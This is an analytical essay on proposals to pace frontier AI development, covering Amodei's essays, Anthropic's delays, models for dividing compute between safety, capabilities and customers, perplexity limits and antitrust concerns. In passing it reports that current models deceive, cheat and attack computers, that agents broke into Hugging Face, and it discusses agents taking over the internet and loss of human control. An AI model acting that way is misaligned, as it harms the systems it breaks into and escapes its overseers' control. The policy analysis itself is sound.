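The first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), appeared in September. In it, Amodei asks companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, an approach he calls pacing. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers now have plenty to study. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even one or two more years before models reached critical levels.

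He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. His plan started with embedded evaluators. Democratic countries and their companies would then agree on standards and limits, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

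The second essay came out on 30 November and outlines a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers would test models and could block both release and internal training.
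- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Above certain capability thresholds, companies couldn't train or release a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The last principle is the only one aimed directly at the safety margin. It resembles the ETOPS rules, which let airlines fly longer routes only if their engines failed less often. Regulators can count engine failures, but nobody has a common unit for a model's capabilities and its safeguards. The law's strictness would therefore depend on someone's judgment of whether the safeguards had improved enough.

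### What Anthropic did

Anthropic has taken several steps without waiting for a law. It postponed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text) for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others are now moving too. Amodei says no incident caused the delay.

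Anthropic gave up sales by holding back models until their safeguards were ready, and it reassigned scarce, expensive staff. This counts against the claim that labs spend their gains on features. Anthropic also used its own models to find security problems in its internal systems, and has fixed more than 18,000 of them. That is far more fixes than its reports to open-source projects have produced, probably because Anthropic has engineers to repair its own code.

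The new waiting period is less impressive. When Anthropic trains a model that pushes the frontier forward, its capabilities researchers must now wait 14 days before using it to develop the next one. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a lab finishes a model every 120 days, and each one lets its researchers work 50% faster than the one before. A 14-day wait would then reduce the research done in each cycle by about 4%, a 60-day wait by 17%, and a 90-day wait by 25%.

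Safety and security researchers can use the new model during the wait, which gives them a two-week head start. Few other measures give safety work this kind of advantage over capabilities work. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and none of the steps on Parekh's list reserves a share of compute for safety. Six weeks is also far less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

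### Redirecting the compute

A pacing rule could instead limit the share of its compute a lab can use to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen designed their system of logging, classifying and auditing workloads partly to make such a rule enforceable. In their hypothetical lab, capabilities work takes 66% of the compute without pacing, including customer requests whose results feed into training. With pacing, that share falls to 20% and customers get 51%.

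Neither figure was measured at a real lab. A cut from 66% to 20% would also slow progress less than it seems. If a lab's total compute grows fourfold a year, then after about ten months, 20% of the total would give it as much compute for capabilities as 66% did before the limit. To hold the amount down for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the share or limit the amount directly.

Other proposals set a minimum for safety, such as 25% of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), mentions another from 2024, in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That minimum can be smaller than 25% of total compute because it applies only to research. If a lab uses 55% of its compute for research of all kinds, a third of that is about 18% of the total.

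### Should customers or researchers give up the compute?

Giving more compute to safety leaves less for other uses. Gan models a single lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. The model covers a dangerous "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of a programmer and ends when it surpasses top human experts. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator can't reduce service to customers by more than a set amount or delay any stage of progress by more than a year, because a rival might overtake the lab.

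The baseline lab gives 50% of its compute to capabilities, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. The speed of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets. Halving the capabilities share to 25% therefore cuts that speed by about 29% at any given point and delays the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months.

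Danger comes from two sources in the model. One is the time a lab spends with a model of a given capability, since each month brings new chances for something to go wrong. The other is each increase in capability, however quickly it happens. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. Half of the learning at the baseline rate needs no compute of its own, because a lab learns from watching the models it already runs. The rest grows with the square root of safety compute:

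learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%).

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% multiplies safety compute by five but learning by only 1.62. If the extra 20 percentage points all came from customers, their share would fall from 45% to 25%, and they would lose about 25% of the service they would otherwise have had during the takeoff period. If the points came from capabilities research instead, the period would end about three months later.

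Gan then compares the sources of compute by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose. A point of compute has the same direct effect on safety wherever it comes from. Taking it from capabilities research also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability level arrives, although the lab spends longer at each level. Near the baseline solution, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm of the longer stay, and compute taken from capabilities research removes 25% more danger.

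Slower research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research no longer needs once the period ends. If customers can use all those chips, taking compute from customers removes 0.084 units of danger for each unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research. If they can't use any of them, the figure for research rises to 0.111, which makes research the better source of compute. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of the lab's compute.

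The baseline allows customers to lose up to 11.5% of the service they would otherwise get during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. A larger allowance favors research as the source, because each further cut hurts customers more. At 34.5% or above, research is the better source no matter how many chips customers could use later.

The answer also depends on research's initial share of compute. If capabilities research takes more than about 64% of the total, slowing it causes so little delay that it should give up the compute for safety even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending does not go to serving paying customers, and concludes that capabilities research should give up the compute there. Some of that 73% may serve free users or safety work, so the figure is weaker evidence than it appears.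 Even so, the usual objection to a safety minimum, that it must hurt customers, is less convincing for Anthropic than for the baseline lab.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With extra safety compute from customers, mostly early |
|---|---|
| 75% | 51% |
| 25% | 14% |

These results use the 11.5% allowance. In both cases the accumulated danger falls by nearly half, and the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point. The starting figure of 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate. The model also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff period, that safety knowledge never goes out of date, and that a regulator can enforce any division of compute.

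The most useful result may be that safety should get a larger share of resources relative to customers at the beginning, because safety knowledge gained early protects the lab through everything that follows. OpenAI's 20% compute promise would have done the opposite if it meant providing most of that compute in the fourth year.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested measuring this with perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

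Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers give a model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word (in practice, each piece of a word) that came next. Suppose it gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower scores are better.

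Perplexity is attractive for a regulator because a lab can calculate it with little compute during training, before anyone has tested the finished model for dangerous abilities. It also improves smoothly, so a regulator can set a limit in advance. In November OpenAI published years of its own data on pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025.

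In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he thought perplexity missed much of what makes models capable, was easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

The last objection seems the most serious. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. A lab that reached the perplexity limit could move its compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and its models would keep getting more capable while their measured perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning in August because of the danger, so the limit could push labs toward the stage that had worried OpenAI most.

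A limit on perplexity could still be useful alongside other limits. It would at least slow one source of progress, and a sudden improvement in perplexity could prompt regulators to look more closely. On its own, it would have the same weakness as a fuel economy rule that sets an easier target for light trucks.

### Relabelling and companies outside the agreement

A lab that has to limit capabilities work could call some of it safety research. Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish descriptions of about 30 projects from outside its capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If mislabelled capabilities work used 10% of the compute outside that category, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If it used 2%, the chance would be about 45%, although a new sample every two weeks would soon improve the odds. Readers would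 still have to recognise that the project was capabilities work.

Research that really does serve both safety and capabilities is a harder problem. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before it knows how well safety research works, as long as safety work has no effect on capabilities. If safety work also speeds up capabilities, a fixed rule can be much worse, because more money for "safety" might then make the danger arrive sooner.

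Competitors outside an agreement could undo it more completely. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one lab would mainly change who led the field. It said that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026) and that anyone who carried on in secret could take the lead. None of the Accord's six signatories is Chinese. An agreement among American rivals is also difficult, because competition law restricts deals to limit output. Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support.

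Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. In Gan's model, moving 25% of compute from capabilities research to safety would cause a three-month delay. That would fit within the lead over China, but it could put a single American lab behind its domestic rivals. The risk of falling behind is therefore a good argument for a rule that covers every American lab, and a weaker argument for having no rule until China agrees to one.

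### Do the leading labs gain from their own proposals?

Critics suspect Amodei of asking for rules that would protect Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning and preparing to sell shares. Trent writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's argument "functions like a moat". When Anthropic proposed strict federal rules in June, Axios expected accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

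The suspicion has some basis. If every lab slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones. Recent laws are meant to spare smaller labs by applying only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but startups dispute that this frees them from extra work, as Lawfare notes. Amodei's plan also includes tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would directly hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

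Other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. A wait that begins when a model advances the frontier would fall mostly on the leading company, because companies that are catching up wouldn't trigger it. Amodei also opposes weakening the right to sue AI companies and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably have asked for a lenient federal law that overrode state laws.

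Self-interest is a good reason to have someone else write a rule's details and check compliance, though it doesn't make the rule bad. Anthropic chose its evaluator, decided what the public could read and withdrew the question about its compute. Under the law Amodei proposes, a government could take those decisions away from the company.
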